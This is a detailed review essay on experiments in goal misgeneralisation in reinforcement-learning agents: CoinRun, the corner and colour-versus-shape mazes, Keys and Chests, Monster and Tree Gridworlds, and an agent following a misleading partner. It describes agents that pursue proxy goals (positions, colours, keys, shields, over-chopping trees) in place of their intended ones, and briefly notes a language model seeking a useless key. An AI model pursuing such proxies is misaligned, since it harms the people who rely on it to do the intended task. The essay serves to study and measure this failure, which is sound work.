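
*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a newer version of the corner maze and specifies its level generator in full. The grid is 13 by 13 squares. For a training level, the generator puts the cheese in the top left corner, makes each other square a wall with 25% probability, and starts the mouse on a random open square. For a test level, it places the walls first, with the same probability, and then puts the cheese and the mouse on random open squares. An episode ends when the mouse collects the cheese or after 128 steps.

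Moving the cheese has two side effects. First, random walls can cut the mouse off from the cheese, so even a perfect agent would fail in some test levels. The paper allows for this by using the score of agents trained entirely on randomly placed cheese as a guide to the best attainable result. Second, the test generator can put a wall in the corner itself, which never happens in training because the cheese is there. The corner is open in 75% of test levels, but in one in sixteen of those, walls on both adjacent squares seal it off. An agent that wanted only to reach the corner could therefore do so in at most about 70% of test levels. In the rest, it can't reach the corner, so its behaviour is weak evidence about its goal.

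The paper also checks competence more directly by scoring the agents on the proxy goal, with 1 point when the mouse first reaches the corner. No agent was trained on this score. Agents trained only with cheese in the corner did well on ordinary levels, but on the test levels they scored poorly for cheese and highly for reaching the corner. Together, these scores are better evidence of skilled pursuit than a low cheese score alone. Reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so a mouse pursuing both goals could often have visited the corner first and then fetched the cheese. The low cheese scores suggest that these agents seldom did.

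Average scores don't show which cheese positions cause trouble, so the paper also tests agents on 122 copies of a single maze. The walls and the mouse's starting square stay the same, but the cheese is on a different square in each copy. A map then colours each square by the agent's score when the cheese is there. An agent that collects cheese only by accident should do well along its usual route to the corner and badly elsewhere, while one that pursues the cheese should do well almost everywhere, although the paper found that some training methods left squares where the agent did badly. These maps isolate the effect of the cheese's position better than the other tests described here, but they cover only one maze and one of the eight training runs for each method.

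### Coins taken by accident

Armstrong and colleagues tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it took the coin in 59.13% of them. We can't infer much from that figure without knowing how often the agent would take the coin by accident.

One way to measure this rate is to make the coin invisible. The coin stays in the level and is still worth 10 points, but it doesn't appear in the network's input image. The agent can then collect it only by accident, while its skill at jumping and dodging should stay the same. Hiding the coin also shouldn't disrupt the network much, because the coin never appeared in the middle of a level during training, so an image without one there resembles the training images.

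In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that the trained agent missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would. So the coin had some influence on the agent, although the 2021 version had said the agent generally ignored it "completely".

Shah and colleagues tested the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, with results averaged over 10 training runs, the agent earned nearly identical rewards in both conditions. They concluded that it got its coins by hitting them at random on the way to the end of the level.

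The two findings may be compatible, because they rest on different measurements. Average reward depends only on the number of coins taken, while Koch and colleagues' count of goal failures in the 2021 paper also depends on whether the agent reached the end. Suppose that in 100 levels with an invisible coin, an agent takes the coin 50 times, reaches the end without it 45 times and dies 5 times. When the coin is visible, the agent hesitates at the unfamiliar sight. It still takes the coin 50 times, but it reaches the end without it 38 times and dies or gets stuck 12 times. Its average reward is the same, but its goal failures fall from 45 to 38. Such an agent would be reacting to the coin without pursuing it. A simpler possibility is that the two groups' agents learned different things. They had different training algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory.

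Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. The script took the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error in this difference is about 0.3 points, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain it. However, the comparison involves one trained agent, and another training run might give a different gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

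This is plausible because the script lacks the trained agent's skills as well as any interest in the coin. For an agent that keeps moving right, the collection rate is roughly a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{takes coin}) = P(\text{gets as far as coin}) \times P(\text{touches coin} \mid \text{gets that far})$$

Suppose the script gets as far as the coin in 74% of levels and touches it in 75% of those, which gives its score of 55.5%. A trained agent that touched the coin at the same rate would need to get that far in only about 79% of levels to score 59.13%. If it got that far in, say, 90% of levels, it would be touching only about 66% of the coins it came to, a lower rate than the script's. The 3.63-point difference is therefore consistent with a slight attraction to the coin, no interest in it, or even a tendency to jump over it. The invisible coin is a better baseline because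 it leaves the agent's skills unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that their score is quite different from the score in Koch and colleagues' 2022 version. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that it had used a different baseline, and agreed that their scoring method was reasonable. Even with the same baseline, the figures would be hard to compare if one is the rate of coins taken and the other is the rate of runs that reach the end without the coin. Those two rates don't add up to 100%, because some agents die or get stuck.

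The baselines show that agents can very often collect the coin by accident in this test. A script that ignores the coin collects it in more than half of the levels, so even a rate of nearly 60% is not evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin. The two tests with invisible coins suggest that the coin had at most a limited influence, and perhaps almost none, which is far less than one would expect if the agent were pursuing it. A better experiment would run one agent on the same levels with the coin visible and then invisible, and report all three outcomes each time.

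Armstrong and colleagues' paper mainly presents a remedy, a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first explores 50 test levels without receiving any rewards. ACE then compares the agent's observations with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, which turn out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximises the average of the two. In another version, a person looks at one picture for each candidate and chooses the right one, and the agent then trains on the test levels for 100,000 steps with its own estimate of that reward. Each score in the table is the share of levels in which the agent took the coin.

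| Agent | Contact with levels of the test type | Coin taken | Lead over the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that moves right | None | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | Explored levels without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with human choice | Explored levels without rewards, then trained on its estimated reward | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

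The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. That figure is the ratio of the agents' leads over the script (16.20 to 3.63), and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Measured in coins taken, the improvement is about 21%. The ACE agents, unlike the standard agent, also had experience of relocated coins, so their scores don't show how an agent behaves when it first meets such levels.

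The result is relevant to the stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation that Shah and colleagues proposed, under which an agent must be able to achieve the intended goal after a little further tuning. After only 100,000 extra steps, 0.05% of the original 200 million, the agent went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. So it seems to have already had most of the skills needed to fetch a misplaced coin before the extra training. But it still failed to take the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and it is unclear how many of those failures were due to a lack of skill.

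### Which place the agent was heading for

The relocation tests show that position influenced these agents more than the rewarded object did. This leaves open whether the agents could learn about the object, and Koch and colleagues' agents did learn to pursue the coin once it appeared elsewhere in a small share of the training levels.

Moving the coin also doesn't reveal which position an agent has learned to seek. Every relocated level still begins at the left and ends with a wall at the right, so an agent that presses right whenever it can behaves almost identically to one that wants to touch the right-hand wall, or one that tries to get as far as possible from its starting point. To separate these goals, an experimenter has to change something other than the coin's position. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared "move right" with "move to the wall" by using a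 wall that the character could pass through.

jbkjr and Langosco suggested that networks prefer such positional goals because they are simple in terms of actions. In CoinRun, the agent only has to move as far right as possible, and they thought the same was true of the maze. A commenter, adamShimi, objected that finding the way to the top right corner seems much more complex than always moving right. The objection looks right to the extent that a maze with only one route to the corner will often require the mouse to move left or down. A mouse that simply preferred to go up and right would get stuck in dead ends. The CoinRun result could come from a habit of pressing right combined with good reflexes, but the maze result is harder to explain without something like a destination.

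Even then, the agent could be heading for the corner of the maze or for a particular square of its input. Koch and colleagues varied the size of their mazes, which should make it harder for an agent to succeed by learning one fixed location. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, every maze fills the same 13 by 13 grid, so the top left corner is always the same square of the agent's input. Placing a smaller maze in the middle of that grid would distinguish these two goals, because its corner would be on a different square.

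## Forcing a choice between two features of the goal

Moving the coin or the cheese makes an agent choose between an object and a place. Placing the object randomly throughout training removes position as a cue, so an experimenter can test which of the object's own features the agent has learned to look for. During training, the target always combines two features, such as a colour and a shape. In the test, each feature appears on a separate object, and the agent must choose between them. The red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment work the same way.

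### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen's Maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test mazes, they replaced this line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both in random places. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem (89% of the time, n = 102). This figure excludes cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way.

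jbkjr and Langosco describe the 2021 version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. In both versions, the agent favoured colour over shape and still found its way through unfamiliar mazes.

However, the agent saw the maze in much less detail than a person would. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the experiment with the original code and noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects remained visible, they were often only one to four coloured pixels.

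The 89% should therefore be compared with the result for an agent that has no preference, which takes whichever object it can see and picks at random if it sees both or neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so this agent would take the gem 65% of the time (50% plus half of the 30-point difference). The observed 89% is well above that, but the evidence for a colour preference is weaker than it looks.

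Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares in which both objects were always visible. It had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They measured skill by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. To measure how often an agent touches an object by accident, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object, which the agent stepped on in about 20% of episodes. They therefore counted an agent that chose an object 80% of the time as fully preferring it.

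They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the test used a green line instead of a red one, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

The proposed explanation depends on how computers store colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red numbers or the green numbers alone. If it relies on green, it can easily detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If it relies on red, it can detect both objects and may go to the line, which looks like a preference for shape. Training rewards both ways of finding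 the yellow line equally, so which one the agent learns is arbitrary.

They checked this with 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which was less than they had expected. Agents trained on a red line against black could detect it only through the red numbers, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to follow shape. But when these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly between the two, which remains unexplained.

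A test of one agent, or even a dozen, can also miss rare outcomes. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled.

### Ranking 24 objects

Brown and Young tested many more combinations of features. Their mazes are 8 by 8 grids in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and the generator discards any maze with open squares that the agent can't reach. The agent earns 1 point for a step that reaches the goal object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached an object.

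The 12 goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made copies of these agents and trained each copy further on one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. Their main analysis covers these 108 agents. For their predictive model, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

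The test objects also include a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The third outcome, reaching neither object, prevents an agent that wanders for 200 steps from counting as having made a choice. This outcome is ambiguous, because the agent may have lost its way or may not be pursuing either object. The agent's own training goal, which appears in 23 of the 276 pairs, helps to separate these explanations. If an agent reliably reaches that goal but reaches neither of two unfamiliar objects, the better explanation is that it is not pursuing them.

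To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young give each object a score V with the Elo system, which was developed for rating chess players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a probability of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. The system handles only two-way contests, so Brown and Young split the three outcomes into pairs. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 30 and neither in 10, then A beats B 60 to 30, A beats "neither" 60 to 10, and B beats "neither" 30 to 10. "Neither" has a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent would more often reach nothing than reach that object.

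Scores like these can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose a ring over a cross, a cross over a plus, and a plus over a ring. Brown and Young therefore fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers all the agents, not just the 108, and excludes pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

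Training didn't require this consistency, because each stage rewarded a single goal object and left open how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar ones. The consistency is evidence against the idea that the agents simply malfunction when they meet unfamiliar objects. It doesn't show that they have goals in any deeper sense, because a simple rule such as "move towards whatever looks most like this patch of pixels" would also produce a consistent ranking.

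### What remains from earlier training

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a score for that feature. Brown and Young used these feature scores to study how a second stage of training affects the goals learned in the first.

Agents trained on one goal and then another still preferred the features of the first, whether or not the two goals shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either. Agents trained on more features also pursued more of the test objects.

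If the two goals share a feature, the second stage of training strengthens the agent's preference for that feature and largely blocks it from learning to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more, but it valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This makes sense because an agent that already heads for red objects will collect red crosses from the start and has little reason to learn about their shape. For some pairs of goals, the training curves show no drop in reward when the goal changes. Psychologists also use the term "blocking" for a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

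Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less when it came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

A tester therefore cannot identify the candidate goals from the final stage of training alone. An agent that heads for blue diamonds would look erratic to someone who knew only that its last reward was for red crosses.

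### Predicting choices from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers and simulates the training of those numbers. It works as follows:

1. A list φ of ten zeros and ones describes each object, with one entry for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for red and a one for cross.
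2. A list w of ten numbers describes the agent. All ten start at the same value, w₀. The agent's value for an object is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. The values determine the choices. When objects a and b are both in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 represents reaching neither.
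4. To simulate a training stage with goal g, the method calculates the probability p of reaching g when it is the only object. It then takes 100 steps, each changing w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is highest when p is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
5. A second stage starts from the values of w at the end of the first and repeats the process with the new goal. If a stage includes a distractor, p also takes the distractor's value into account.

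The matrix S, the constant τ and the starting value w₀ together contain 57 adjustable numbers. Brown and Young chose them to make the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible, and used the same values for every agent.

Without distractors, simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's solution for w also gives the new value of any other object x:

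$$v_x^{\text{new}} = v_x^{\text{old}} + \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g^{\text{old}}\right)\frac{s(x,g)}{s(g,g)}, \qquad s(x,g) = \phi_x \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g$$

Here s(x, g) measures how similar x is to the goal. Training raises the goal's value to 1/τ, and the values of other objects rise or fall according to their similarity to it. This explains blocking. A goal that shares a feature with an earlier goal already has a fairly high value, so the difference in brackets is small and training changes the values little.

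Under this formula with the fitted numbers (τ = 0.698), a trained agent reaches its own goal about 81% of the time. After training on a red cross, the model reaches a lone blue cross 64% of the time. That falls to 31% if training on a red diamond comes first, and to 55% if it comes second.

The same calculation gives the following predictions for agents that have to choose between the colour and the shape of their only training goal.

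| Training goal | Test objects | Follows shape | Follows colour | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, red diamond | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond, red cross | 29% | 35% | 36% |

The model predicts that the first agent will mostly follow shape and the second will lean slightly towards colour. Brown and Young observed a stronger version of the same reversal in their real agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

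Over the whole dataset, the model correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Accuracy falls to 79.03% when the predictions cover only the choice between the two objects and not how often the agent reaches neither. This is the more relevant figure for a test of preferences. On the same measure, a version that uses only the last training stage achieves 71.69%, while one that leaves out the order of the stages achieves 78.58%, close to the full model. So an agent's earlier training matters, but the order of the stages explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

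The percentages come from the same data that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but overfitting doesn't seem to be a serious problem. The model's average error, where zero is perfect, rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half the 0.378 that comes from giving all three outcomes equal probability.

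### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape, while Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more. Their setups differ in so many ways that the results need not contradict each other.

The size of the objects is an obvious difference between the studies. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a square was only two or three pixels wide, so the agent often had little information about shape. Object size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line in a small maze where both objects were clearly visible.

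The choice of colours may matter as much. Yellow uses two of the three colour channels and shares one of them with red, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green use one channel each. Their black objects were the same colour as the walls, and black was the weakest feature. The choice of shapes matters too. In their fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If they had used only diamonds, they might have concluded that colour was the stronger cue.

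The agents also differed. Langosco and colleagues trained a deeper network for 200 million steps against varied backgrounds, while Brown and Young trained a shallower one for 3 million steps per stage. Brown and Young used a single random seed for each agent, though they argue that having many similar agents serves much the same purpose as using several seeds.

Research on image recognition doesn't settle the matter either. Brown and Young cite two studies as evidence that convolutional networks, the type both groups used, are generally biased towards shape. In one, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues found that networks trained on a large collection of photographs tended to match objects by shape rather than colour. But the strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed.

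The other study offers less support than the citation suggests. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) adapted a test from child psychology in which a child sees an object with an unfamiliar name and chooses whether the object that matches it in shape, colour or texture has the same name. Their networks developed a preference for shape only after training with names that depended on shape. Before any training, their convolutional network chose the colour match slightly more often than the shape match (42% against 38%). Networks trained with names that depended on colour developed a preference for colour, with less data.

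In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used a design much closer to the maze tests. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well, and the test images separated these cues. All three types of network they tried overwhelmingly followed colour. The researchers argue that networks tend to learn the cue with the shortest description, and that colour is simpler to describe than shape. On this view, we should expect Langosco and colleagues' result but still need an explanation for Brown and Young's.

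A forced choice may also measure how conspicuous a feature is rather than how much the network depends on it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this objection to a well-known experiment in which networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. The networks mostly classified them by texture, but the texture also filled the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking the background was enough to produce a 66% preference for shape.

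Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy the network loses. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture, but only 28% when they scrambled the local shapes. An equivalent maze test would give the line-trained agent a red line alone, then a yellow gem alone, and measure how reliably it reaches each. If it reached both equally well, its preference for the gem in a direct choice would not mean it had failed to learn the shape.

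Neither maze study varied object size, object colour and network type one at a time, so neither can show which difference is responsible. For now, it seems safest to apply each result only to the objects and networks tested, rather than to colour and shape in general.

### When the choice is a failure

In CoinRun, the test levels still contain the coin, and the training reward still applies. In the line-and-gem maze, the training reward was for reaching a yellow line, but the test mazes don't contain one, so someone has to decide how the reward extends to the new objects. "Reach something yellow" and "reach a line" fit the training equally well, so the agent's 89% could count as success or failure.

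Langosco and colleagues call the agent's behaviour goal misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems", and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach the same condition. If the designers never decided which feature mattered, the agent had no intended goal to miss. The test then shows a bias of the learner, which jbkjr and Langosco say determines the outcome whenever the training reward has no straightforward extension.

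That is different from when the designers had a clear intention but their training didn't convey it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently around red school buses if it had met only yellow ones. Nobody would accept the excuse that the training left the matter open, because the car is supposed to be careful around school buses of any colour. The code-labelling model that Friedl and colleagues discuss is similar, because they want accurate labels even for faults that the engineer would miss. Their result about ambiguous training therefore describes a real risk of failure.

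Testers can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the intended feature before they run the test. Otherwise they can easily decide, after seeing the agent's choice, that the other feature was the one that mattered. They also need at least one test object that clearly satisfies the intention. Many of Brown and Young's pairs contain no such object, since training on a red cross doesn't determine whether an agent should prefer a green circle or a blue ring. Brown and Young therefore describe their subject as goal generalisation, of which misgeneralisation is one case.

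If the designers prefer one feature, they can build that preference into training. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi suggested adding objects of the same colour but different shapes, so that the agent would have to learn the shape. Some of Brown and Young's distractors could serve this purpose. When a maze contains a red cross that earns a reward and a red ring that doesn't, an agent that heads for anything red will waste steps on the ring and lose 0.1 points per step. Other researchers have used a maze with cheese and a dish to study how many such levels training needs.

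## Changing amounts, episode length and companions

In the tests described so far, the proxy was a place or a visible feature of the target. An agent can also learn to pursue something because it helped earn reward during training. Keys earn no reward themselves, but an agent that grabs every key will do well where locked chests are plentiful. An experimenter can test whether the agent is pursuing the keys or the chests by keeping the objects and rules the same and changing the circumstances that made keys so useful.

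Langosco and colleagues call such proxies *instrumental goals*, because in training they are only a means to the intended goal. They expect agents to learn them partly because the steps towards a reward often occur more often than the reward. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproductive success but has produced people who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

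### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests, an environment Barnett had proposed, from a Procgen game called Heist. According to the package description, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, a Heist player has to find keys in a maze to open coloured locks and steal the gem behind them. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes twice as many keys as chests.

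An example with a straight corridor shows why training can fail to penalize an agent for hoarding keys. The corridor has an object every 10 steps, and the agent starts 10 steps before the first one. In training, the objects are, in order, a key, a chest, a key and three more chests. In the test, a chest replaces every key and a key replaces every chest. Each chest is worth 1 point, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step as in Langosco and colleagues' training.

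| Agent | Training: chests opened at steps | Training return | Test: chests opened at steps | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens chests as soon as possible | 20 and 40 | 1.94 | 30 and 70 | 1.90 |
| Collects all keys, then opens chests | 20 and 40 | 1.94 | 30 and 110 | 1.87 |
| Collects all keys, then stops | 20 | 0.98 | 30 | 0.97 |

In training, the first two agents behave identically. Keys are scarce, so both agents need every one, and the first chest is on the way to the second key. In the test corridor, the hoarder walks on to fetch two useless keys before turning back for the last chest. The detour takes 40 steps but reduces the return by only about 2%. A tester who counted only opened chests would give the two agents the same score.

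The agent that stops after the last key misses a chest in both corridors, so training puts some pressure on it to pursue chests. This pressure is weak when chests are plentiful. After the last key in the training corridor, three unopened chests are just ahead, and an agent that wandered about would probably bump into one. In the test corridor, the only unopened chest at that point is 50 steps back.

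Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It could still find its way around unfamiliar mazes, so it had kept its navigation skill. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Its average return was much lower in the mazes with many keys than in training. A delay like the one in the corridor could hardly explain a large drop, so the agent must also have left chests unopened, unless the test mazes offered less reward to begin with.

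One reason may be the inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed there. This behavior looks like pursuing keys, but it is also incompetent, since the agent cannot collect a key twice. The agent had trained where keys were scarce, so it may rarely have seen several in the corner. Hiding the display would be unfair, because the agent has no memory and needs the display to tell whether it is carrying a key.

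In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi proposed describing the agent's goal instead as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". He asked whether the agent moves on to the chests when it doesn't get stuck at the inventory. If it reliably opens every chest after collecting too many keys, it is pursuing the intended goal with a wasteful plan, which is closer to a failure of skill than to a failure of goal.

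The agent's behavior after it picks up the last key would decide between the two descriptions. A tester could start it in a maze with no loose keys, two keys in its inventory and two chests in dead ends. If adamShimi is right, the agent should take nearly the shortest route to each chest. If its goal is mainly to get keys, it should wander or head for the inventory. Two scripted agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, would be a better baseline than the training score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later rebuilt the game to compare training methods. A language model has since shown a similar tendency to seek a useless key.

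### Shields after the danger is over

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episode. The 14 by 14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, which makes them faster than the agent on average. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

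The agent of interest trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present. Collecting shields was therefore associated with good results throughout its training, although shields themselves earned no points. Shah and colleagues then let it play for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, so the longer episodes often left the agent with no monsters, a situation it had rarely met in training.

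The comparison also included agents trained on episodes of 100 and 200 steps and an agent that moved at random. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the random agent's rate, which suggests that they did so only by accident. The 25-step agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. It was still good at collecting things, so it had not suffered a general loss of skill.

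But the 25-step agent did not ignore apples either. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would all have worked in its training, from preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring them, and the agent's behaviour fell somewhere in the middle. The agent ate some apples during training and received points for them, which could have separated these goals, but the episodes were so short that an agent with the wrong preference still performed well.

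### Chopping down the last tree

The same group's Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. An agent on a board of 10 by 10 squares earns 1 point for every tree it chops, and it keeps learning without the board ever resetting. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. If n trees are left and n is less than 10, the probability of a new tree is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

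The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% per step with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. In the long run, the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it should leave most standing and chop only the surplus.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually 10 trees, and getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Chopping speed is the element correlated with reward, but the agent's growing skill eventually changes the conditions that made speed useful. Shah and colleagues treat all experience up to a given moment as training and whatever the agent does next as the test. Soon after its reward first peaked, the agent had cleared nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the board on which it was learning. It then received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to spare trees.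 When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

To measure how eager the agent was to chop at each stage, they took a copy of its policy and ran it for 200 steps on separate boards, where any chopped tree reappeared immediately. They then calculated its *affinity* for trees:

$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n^{\pi} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

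Here ρ is the return with n trees on the board for the agent's policy π, a random policy and a greedy policy that always goes for trees. An affinity of 0 means the agent chops about as much as the random policy, and 1 means it chops as much as the greedy one. Because the number of trees stays fixed, the calculation separates the agent's tendency to chop from the state of the forest it has created.

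Around the time of the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three remained. By the end, its affinity was near zero with six trees or fewer and rose sharply from seven. Its low affinity with few trees was therefore not a sign of incompetence, since the same agent chopped well when there were many. Shah and colleagues point out that the measure is flawed because it places trees at random, whereas in the real run the agent chops the nearest trees first and the remaining ones tend to be further away.

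The collapse may not be a failure of goal. The agent had little experience of a nearly bare board, so it may not have learned how growth depends on the number of trees. Shah and colleagues' own definition requires that a little further tuning would bring out the intended behaviour, and the agent took a long time to recover. But the delay is weak evidence about what the agent could have learned quickly. If all 256 boards were bare, a new tree would appear on one of them only about once in 3,900 steps, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from.

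### Following the wrong partner

The agent that followed a misleading partner, mentioned earlier as an example of harm, was built to learn a task by watching someone else do it, not to demonstrate a wrong goal. The Cultural General Intelligence Team described that work in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the behaviour came out of this earlier work and that they did not design it.

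The agent has to keep cycling through the coloured spheres of a hilly world in the right order. The first sphere always gives 1 point, and after that each correct sphere adds 1 point and each incorrect one subtracts 1. Only one order and its reverse are correct, so with five spheres a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, a scripted partner appears and disappears at random. The agent gets no reward for following it, although an extra part of the training teaches the network to track the partner's position.

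The partner's route is the element that correlates with reward. Shah and colleagues tested the agent with an "anti-expert" partner that stayed present throughout but always went to a wrong sphere next. An agent that follows it loses 1 point at each sphere after the first, so it ends up with −18 after 20 spheres. The researchers compared the agent's score in this test with its scores alongside a correct partner and a randomly moving one, and with the score of a random policy. Even the random policy scored far higher than the agent did with the anti-expert, although the agent's observations included its rewards.

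The agent seems to have learned to reproduce what its partner demonstrated, rather than just to follow the partner. In an earlier test by the original team, the partner took a wrong route for half of an episode and then disappeared, and the agent went on repeating the wrong route alone. An agent whose only goal was to stay close to its partner would have had no reason to do this.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the published version of the research, that the agent might remember either a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears, while keeping their order the same. An agent that remembers the path would then walk to where the spheres used to be.

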